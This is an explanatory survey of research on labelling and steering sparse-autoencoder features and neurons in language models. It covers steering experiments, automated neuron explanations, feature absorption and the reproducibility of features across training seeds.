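The Golden Gate Bridge feature is easy to label, but it is harder to choose a label for one of the features from the 1-million-feature SAE. This feature is active on a short Python function that is meant to add "left" and "right" but misspells "right" as "rihgt". From this one example, it could be a feature for Python, for spelling mistakes or for errors in code.

Templeton and colleagues used new inputs to distinguish between these possibilities. The feature was active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it isn't a general detector of misspellings. It was also active on division by zero and on an instruction to repeat a word −1 times, neither of which contains a misspelling. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though perhaps not all,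 since they suspect other features represent other kinds.

They then clamped the feature in both directions. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model respond to the faulty code with the number the function would have returned without the mistake. When they also added the marker that begins a new line of Python, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, but this result depended on the details of the prompt.

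This is better evidence for a feature's label than a model talking about bridges. A direction that only made error messages more likely could explain the invented message, and perhaps the absence of a message, but it would not obviously explain the corrected function.

### Most activations are weak

Soon after the Claude results came out, a reader objected in an online discussion that, by Anthropic's own grades, the typical passage where the bridge feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. The reader said the feature's name describes only its strongest activations, which are rare, and compared this to naming water after drowning, which is a small part of what water does.

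This is easy to miss because researchers often divide a feature's activation range into equal bands and show a few examples from each. Even if 95% of the activations fall in the lowest band, that band gets no more space than the others. The reader proposed stating what share of the activations each band contains.

The main reply in that discussion was that larger activations matter more, so a test should weight activations by size. Suppose a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on 1,000 tokens. Its value is 8 on the 100 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on the other 900. Only 10% of the activations fit the label, but they make up 64% of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues had already made this argument about the Arabic feature, since most of its total activation came from Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity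 without making the reconstruction much worse.

Weighting by activation makes sense within one feature, because doubling the activation doubles what the feature adds to the residual stream, but it works much less well for comparing features. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. A feature for California was among the five with the largest effect but ranked 97th by activation. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it still shows that a weakly active feature can be important.

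The commenter who argued for weighting also saw a problem with ignoring weak activations. A later part of the model might combine the bridge feature with a feature for positive sentiment. Someone who understood only the bridge feature's strong activations could not explain what that part does when the bridge feature is weak. A concept such as deception might be represented entirely by weak activations of several features whose labels don't mention it. The commenter cited the code-error experiment as evidence against this possibility, since pushing down one feature was enough to make the model ignore the error. But that experiment set the feature to minus five times its maximum, which might overwhelm the contributions of other features, so setting it to zero would have been a fairer test.

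Another response is to build SAEs that have no weak activations. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs whose features can only be zero or one. These features were easier to interpret, but the reconstruction was worse, and more of the features were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. After adjusting the interpretability scores for how often features were active, the researchers found that ordinary SAEs did slightly better. They suggest that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove, in which case weak activations are not just a flaw of one SAE design.

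### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, because outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3 Sonnet. The experiments used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature labels written by a language model.

The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger on sentences more closely related to coffee. When prompted with "My favorite drink is", the unedited model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but with the feature turned up it wrote about coffee. Turning the feature down removed the mention of coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink grown in Brazil.

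Other features had inaccurate labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues pushed it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". Steering confirmed that the label was wrong, but only because someone thought to try a funeral. A test on prompts about drinks might well have seemed to confirm the original label. Similarly, a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on the "exposure" of a photograph.

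Some features depended heavily on context in ways that their labels didn't suggest. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Another feature, labelled as being about coffee's origins and cultural significance, behaved more as its label suggested. It was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

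Layer 18 alone has five features with labels about coffee. This could be an example of *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues saw a single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE become two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the five coffee labels describe real differences, each feature should respond most to words that fit its label. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words for each label and compared the activations, rescaled to each feature's maximum. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five word lists. Across the whole model, they found over 150 features whose labels mention coffee, and three of these had identical labels but behaved differently.

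Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common the failures are. Many of the failures are also failures of labelling. A feature that responds to "coff", for example, has a consistent function, even if it isn't one researchers hoped to find. The study is best read as a warning against assuming that other features will behave as predictably as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

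### How strongly to steer

The same study found that steering works best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The right strength also varied by feature. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the stated favourite drink to coffee at strength 5, but to hot tea at 6 and 8, by which point the grammar was getting worse. With a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the model named the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength Ronge and colleagues reported.

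The soccer result may mean less than it seems, because the model was choosing words partly at random and a slight disturbance can switch it from one common answer to another. A random-direction control would show whether soccer had anything to do with the tennis feature.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured the effect of strength more systematically. Louapre wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with its bridge feature turned up, which Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. The experiment used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and an Eiffel Tower feature whose highest observed value was 4.77. Another language model graded the replies from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently.

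Below a strength of about 5, almost nothing happened. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear in the replies and their quality fell. Above 10, the model produced repetitive gibberish. The best value was 8.5, slightly less than twice the observed maximum, whereas Anthropic had used five to ten times the maximum on Claude. Louapre could not explain the difference. No single strength suited every prompt. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and broke down at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11.

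Across 400 prompts, the best setting scored 0.44 on a combined measure that is low if any of the three grades is low. The unedited model scored 1.67 when instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply. Holding the feature at a fixed value, as Anthropic had done, produced more mentions of the tower than adding a fixed amount to it, without making the replies less fluent.

### Unintended effects

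While Louapre was trying to change one thing, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Durmus and colleagues, looked at what else changes. The researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's scores on two tests of general knowledge and medical questions held up fairly well for all 29 features, but they fell sharply outside that range. This "sweet spot", as Ronge and colleagues point out, shows only where steering does little damage, and steering a feature that had no effect would also leave the scores intact.

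Within the range, some features had the effects their labels suggest. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Two features labelled as neutrality and as multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test. Other features had effects that were hard to predict from the texts that activate them. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age bias. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

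Durmus and colleagues chose the features by the texts that activate them, but a feature's effects on the output may not match those texts. An automatic label such as "gender bias" also gives only the topic, not whether strengthening the feature increases or reduces bias. The measurements are somewhat noisy because the researchers estimated each answer from ten samples. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered. In preliminary comparisons, ordinary prompting was about as targeted as steering, so unintended effects may not be unique to steering with features.

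Later work on steering has found similar trade-offs. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a commercial tool that chooses which features to steer based on a written request. The tool substantially degraded the model's performance even when it produced the requested behaviour. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* studied steering to stop models from refusing harmless requests and from making claims that their sources don't support. Steering was effective and mostly preserved fluency, unrelated abilities and closely related behaviours, but it consistently failed to preserve those related behaviours when the kind of input changed.

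## GPT-2 neurons explained by GPT-4

Researchers examined the features in the previous section a few at a time, which is too slow for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4, write a label for every one of these neurons, and then scored the labels automatically (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), their method is now part of nearly all work on SAE features. But the labels are based only on the texts that activate a neuron, and in later tests they were a poor guide to how the neuron affects the model's output.

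### Explain, simulate, compare

The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The researchers run a large number of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and pick out those where the neuron is most active. GPT-4 receives these excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives the label and some excerpts without activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated value is an average weighted by GPT-4's probabilities, so if it gives 0 a probability of 0.7 and 10 a probability of 0.3, the value is 3.
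3. **Compare.** The label's score is the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains few informative tokens. The researchers therefore also computed a score on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. This kind of sample failed one of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks.

More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI's summary says the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). OpenAI's researchers also searched that layer for directions that would be easier to label, alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label better. This raised the average to 0.718. The higher score shows that GPT-4 can describe some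 directions well, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them, because the search optimized only how well each direction fit its label.

Bills and colleagues also devised a score that involves editing the model. Let $m(x)$ be the model's next-token probabilities on a text $x$, $m_s(x)$ the same with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and $m_\mu(x)$ the same with the neuron held at its average. If $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, the score is

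$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(m_s(x),\, m(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(m_\mu(x),\, m(x)\big)} .$$

The score equals 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average activation. Computing it takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Even this score doesn't test whether the label describes the neuron's effect. A perfect simulation leaves the output unchanged whatever that effect is. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" would be accurate whether the neuron signals to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter or helps to count sentences.

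### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels of 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with the highest-scoring labels, those that scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and on no other text, then looked for fitting text that left the neuron inactive and other text that activated it.

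For the first kind, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the text fitted the label. The researchers checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed the invalid ones.

The average sensitivity (which the paper calls precision) was 0.64, and the average specificity (which it calls recall) was 0.50. So the neurons were inactive on about a third of the text that fitted their labels, and half of the text that activated them did not fit the labels. The labels were still informative, since their average F1 was 0.56, while the same labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

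The errors were often systematic. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled as small or minor changes, was about equally active on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". In most cases, though, the activating text that the label didn't cover formed a coherent, unrelated concept, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

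Such labels can score above 0.8 because this kind of sample rarely contains the text that would reveal an error, which is also why it failed the sanity check. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues compute their score from five top-activating excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", then 99.5% of the time none of the five will contain it, and the label can get a perfect score. A test with equal numbers of both years would find a sensitivity of 0.5.

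### Swapping activations between prompts

The second half of the audit used interchange to test whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is" correctly. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them their activations from the second prompt while the model runs the first should change its answer from 2024 to 2001.

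Huang and colleagues built twelve tasks of this kind, two for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names. One task was to name a country's capital, and another was to convert miles to kilometres. GPT-2 XL could solve every task without edits. For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs of prompts and measured how often a swap produced the other prompt's answer.

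They swapped groups of neurons rather than one at a time, because MLP layers spread concepts over many neurons. They compared three ways of choosing the group:

- neurons whose GPT-4 labels matched the concept, starting with the highest scores;
- neurons that were active on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and inactive on the other tokens;
- random neurons.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did no better than random ones. The one exception was numbers, where choosing by label beat random choice but did much worse than choosing by activity on the test prompts. Swapping the whole first MLP layer had a strong effect, and about 80% of that effect came from the 20% of its neurons whose activity best matched the concept. Swapping later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped several in a row. They never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

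A label about numbers could be right even if the neuron plays no part in converting miles, and Huang and colleagues accept that failing on one task doesn't rule out success on another. Redundancy could also hide the contribution of a small group of neurons. But neither point explains why choosing neurons by activity worked so much better than choosing them by label. Choosing by activity also relied only on what activates the neurons, so the activations contained useful information about which neurons mattered, and the labels omitted much of it. The comparison somewhat favours choosing by activity, because that method used the test prompts themselves.

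Some of the loss may come from vague wording in the labels. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and whether "pizza and related food items" includes other Italian food. They suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations that people intend to rely on.

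### Labels based on effects

One response is to label a feature by what it changes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed *intervention scoring*, which they tested on SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature they took 40 passages and cut each one off at the first token where the feature was active. On ten of these, a language model saw which next tokens became more probable when the feature was turned up, and wrote a label $z$. On the other 30, Gemma wrote up to eight more tokens with and without the edit. A scoring model then read each continuation and computed the probability of the label as a description of it. The score is

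$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{edited text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{unedited text})\big].$$

If the label is ten times as probable after the edited text, for example, $S$ is about 2.3.

A strong enough edit can force the model to repeat one word, which is easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at equal edit strength, measured by how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities rather than by the size of $\alpha$. With this control, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random one, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones.

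At layer 32, features whose ordinary labels matched their activations poorly tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes the model write words related to reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. A single word can describe the feature's effect, but describing where it is active would require describing much of the model's earlier computation.

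*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes two low-compute ways to find out what a feature promotes. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic feature, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then writes a label from either list.

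The study tested these labels and ordinary ones in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one written with the feature turned up and two with other features turned up, and had to pick the one that matched the label. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. These are the percentages of labels that passed:

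| Source of the label | Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: input | Output | SAE features of Gemma 2 2B: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Output weights | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Measured change in logits | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| All three | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |

The SAE columns are for features of the residual stream. The first row for neurons shows the gap most clearly. Most ordinary labels described the input well enough to pass an easy test, but were hardly better than guessing about the output. Labels based on effects did slightly better on output, but not everywhere. For SAE features of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary labels passed the output test more often (71.8%) than labels based on output weights (64.2%).

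A feature's input and output can also be two parts of one function. One feature is active on text about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Neither description is a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the input and output labels of 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and described complementary aspects for 23. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear relation.

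Output labels also helped with "dead" features, which are not active on any text in the sample used to label them. The researchers took 1,850 of these from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tested, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. The beginning-of-text marker followed by one of these tokens was enough to activate many of the features.

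### Two scores for one feature

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each SAE feature a separate score for input and output. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, the researchers turn the feature up while the model reads "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked token on the list. If its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and its probability is $p$, they compute

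$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

and subtract the value without the edit.

In a sample of 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of each model tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and in between both scores are low. About 60% of all features have an output score below 0.01.

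A layer-8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately did little, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

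High scores on both are rare partly because of how Arad and colleagues define them. Both scores use the same list of tokens, so a feature can do well on both only if it is active on a word and then makes the model write that word or a close variant again, which is seldom useful. A feature that is active on "trade" and promotes "war" would have an input score of zero, although its input is clear. The result is good evidence that the features active on a word are usually not the ones that make the model write it, but it doesn't show that features with a clear input lack a clear effect.

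### How well SAE features steer

The choice of feature matters for a dispute about whether SAEs are useful for steering at all. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. It uses the same three grades as Louapre, each from 0 to 2, for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is their harmonic mean. SAE features did badly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better. At least at layer 20, so did a direction computed as the average activations on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

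Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used poorly chosen features. They repeated the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and discarded features with output scores below 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
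| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, selected | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is true only relative to AxBench's figures. Compared with their own results for all features, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench's figures was there before selection, so it must come from other differences in how they ran the test. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature, so discarding a feature apparently discards its concept too, and the average after selection then covers only the concepts that are easier to steer. With these reservations, selected SAE features are competitive with other edits to the activations, but they score about half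 as well as a prompt.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better at steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict which texts activate the feature, and measured steering with AxBench's method. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the rankings order every pair of SAEs the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. It was 0.30, which means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for the least sparse.

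Wang and colleagues also propose a different way to select features. They turn a feature up and measure the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j ,$$

the average negative log-probability of the model's $k$ likeliest next tokens. Features that change this number most, in either direction, are candidates for steering. The selected features steered 53% better on average than those chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score, even though the criterion ignores which tokens change. Among them, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't say whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE.

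Many studies choose steering features by how closely their activity tracks the target behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features that track it most closely was not consistently the best choice across the methods and tasks it covered. It suggests also including related features, since the SAE may have split one concept across several features.

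### AI agents as labellers

The 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues has 20 tasks. Each task specifies a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filings or descriptions of symptoms, and one layer of Gemma 2 9B to search. The agent writes up to 64 test passages at a time, checks which features they activate, and revises the passages before submitting a single feature. A good agent will include near misses, such as English text about Portugal, to rule out features that respond to the topic instead of the language.

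To test steering, a judge rates from 0 to 4 how strongly Gemma's replies express the concept. The score is the increase in this rating over the unedited model or a random direction, whichever has the higher rating, as a percentage of the full scale. The best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points, and the experts' by 2.3.

The agents were weak at steering partly because of the design. The search tool reports only activations, so an agent can't test a feature's effect before submitting it, while some of the experts' features came from a public list recommended for steering. The agents also made mistakes, such as misreading their measurements or confusing a document's format with its subject. But their task was much like GPT-4's in 2023, since they chose features by what activates them. An agent that could also steer during the search might do considerably better.

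## First-letter features that miss some of their words

Even a carefully written label can be inaccurate because of how researchers train SAEs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this with the task of naming a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on most words that start with S, and anyone reading its examples would label it "starts with S". But it is inactive on "short". The model can still name the first letter of "short", but the SAE represents that information as part of a separate feature for the word itself. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

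### Checking features against a probe

A word's spelling doesn't show whether the model represents its first letter at a given layer. To find out, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, for each letter. Each probe uses the residual stream at a word to predict whether the word starts with its letter. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. If a probe correctly predicts that a new word starts with its letter while the matching SAE feature is inactive, the information is in the activations but the feature has missed it.

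Each probe was matched with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction. None of the public SAEs for Gemma had matched features that identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active features per token, the first-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity. In SAEs with many active features per token, they tended to have low specificity and high sensitivity.

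The "starts with S" feature comes from a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 features and has an F1 of 0.81. On "short", a feature for variants of that word is active instead. The word feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's similarity. But the word feature's value is about five times as high, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

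To check whether Gemma uses the "starts with S" component of the feature for "short", Chanin and colleagues showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of "short". They scored the answer by the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the others. Setting the word feature to zero lowered the score by more than 6, while setting any other feature to zero changed it by well under 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from the word feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The word feature therefore affects spelling through its "starts with S" component.

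### Why training favours absorption

Absorption happens when one concept implies another, because an SAE can then describe both with one active feature. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $w$ be the directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short". If we ignore everything else, the activation vector is $h = s + w$ on "short" and $h = s$ on any other S-word.

The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction. On "short", both features have the value 1, so the sparsity penalty applies to a sum of 2.

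Now change the dictionary. The first feature's encoder becomes $s - w$ and its decoder direction stays $s$. The second feature's encoder stays $w$ and its decoder direction becomes $s + w$. On "short", the values are

$$z_1 = \max\big(0,\ (s-w)^\top (s+w)\big) = 0, \qquad z_2 = w^\top (s+w) = 1,$$

and the reconstruction is $z_2(s+w) = s + w$, which is exactly right. On other S-words, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, which is also exactly right.

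| Dictionary | Sum of values on "short" | Sum on another S-word | Total for 100 S-words, 5 of them "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 1 | 105 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower training loss. Many SAEs also require decoder directions to have length one. In that case $z_2$ must be $\sqrt{2}$, and the total is about 102, still less than 105. Chanin and colleagues prove that without this requirement, every small step from the separate dictionary towards the absorbed one lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect. Gradient descent can therefore reach the absorbed dictionary gradually.

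Absorption depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S", since otherwise the feature for "short" would add an $s$ that isn't there. When researchers trained an SAE on four artificial concepts that occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one concept always implied another, the SAE showed absorption. When the implication held only 95% of the time, they saw *partial absorption*: the general feature's value fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the specific concept was present. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest values also show absorption, even though they have no penalty term, because using one feature for two concepts frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

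### Absorption and splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, which turned one San Francisco feature into eleven in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues found a split in layer 0 between a feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and one for words starting with capital "L". This split does little harm, because each feature has an accurate label and the two together cover the concept. After absorption, the general feature keeps its label but doesn't fire on some of the words the label covers, and a reader wouldn't guess this from the label.

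To measure splitting, the researchers trained a classifier on the single best SAE feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They then looked for words on which all of these features were inactive but the probe was right. Such a word counted as absorbed if the SAE feature with the largest effect on the answer met two conditions. Its direction had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's, and its effect had to exceed the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate for a letter is

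$$\frac{\text{words counted as absorbed}}{\text{words starting with the letter that the probe identifies}} .$$

This is probably an underestimate, because the test misses partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the concept together. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter information away from the word. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active features per token. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, replaces the suppression step with a measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, so its version also works in later layers.

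Absorption rates can be high. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used SAEBench's tests and reports a rate of 0.49 for an SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token. The paper also reports absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on Lily and Sue, which had features of their own. The Arabic-script feature's gap at the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active, may be an earlier example.

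### A suppression test that changes nothing

Absorption can make a suppression test misleading. On "short", the value of the "starts with S" feature is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. A researcher could conclude that Gemma doesn't use the first letter of "short", although the experiment on the word feature shows that it does. An average over many S-words would understate how much Gemma uses first letters, because every fully absorbed word adds an effect of zero.

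Suppressing several first-letter features together would address redundancy, but it would not address this problem unless researchers knew to include the feature for the specific word. It is safer to check first that the first-letter feature is active on the test inputs. If a probe exists, researchers can also project its direction out of the activations, which removes that component whichever SAE feature represents it.

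Absorption might also explain why some edits work on some words but not others. Chanin and colleagues set the feature for a word's first letter to zero and set the feature for another letter to the value it usually has on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model answer with the new letter, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. The edits worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000, as one would expect if absorption was the cause, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was.

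### The same data, different features

In the spelling task, the probe shows that the gap at "short" is in the SAE's dictionary, not in the model. Most features have no such probe. Another way to test whether a feature reflects the model is to retrain the SAE and check whether the feature reappears.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature of one SAE with a feature of another, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

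Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small open model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features found in more SAEs had better labels on average, but some unshared features also had good labels. One was labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a vague label about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56.

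Absorption is probably not the main reason Paulo and Belrose's SAEs disagree. They point out that allowing fewer active features per token makes absorption worse, but doing so made their SAEs agree more.

The figures also depend on what counts as the same feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser test, counting a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any feature there had a similar decoder direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

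Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features were also more likely to have labels about fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from regions where different sets of axes describe the data equally well, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same points on a map. In an artificial test, the researchers put 20 concepts in a two-dimensional plane and 80 in a larger space. SAEs trained with different seeds found almost the same features for the 80, but the features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs occupy similar subspaces, but this is only loose agreement because the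 subspaces have an effective dimension around 60% of the whole space. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature has this cause.

If a feature reappears in SAEs trained with different seeds, that is useful evidence that it reflects the model. Few features were stable on a GPT-2 with random weights, although many automatic labels still scored well. Baselines with random dictionaries also expose this problem with label scores. But a stable feature can still miss some of its words, because training rewards absorption whatever the seed, and the same exception could appear in every SAE.

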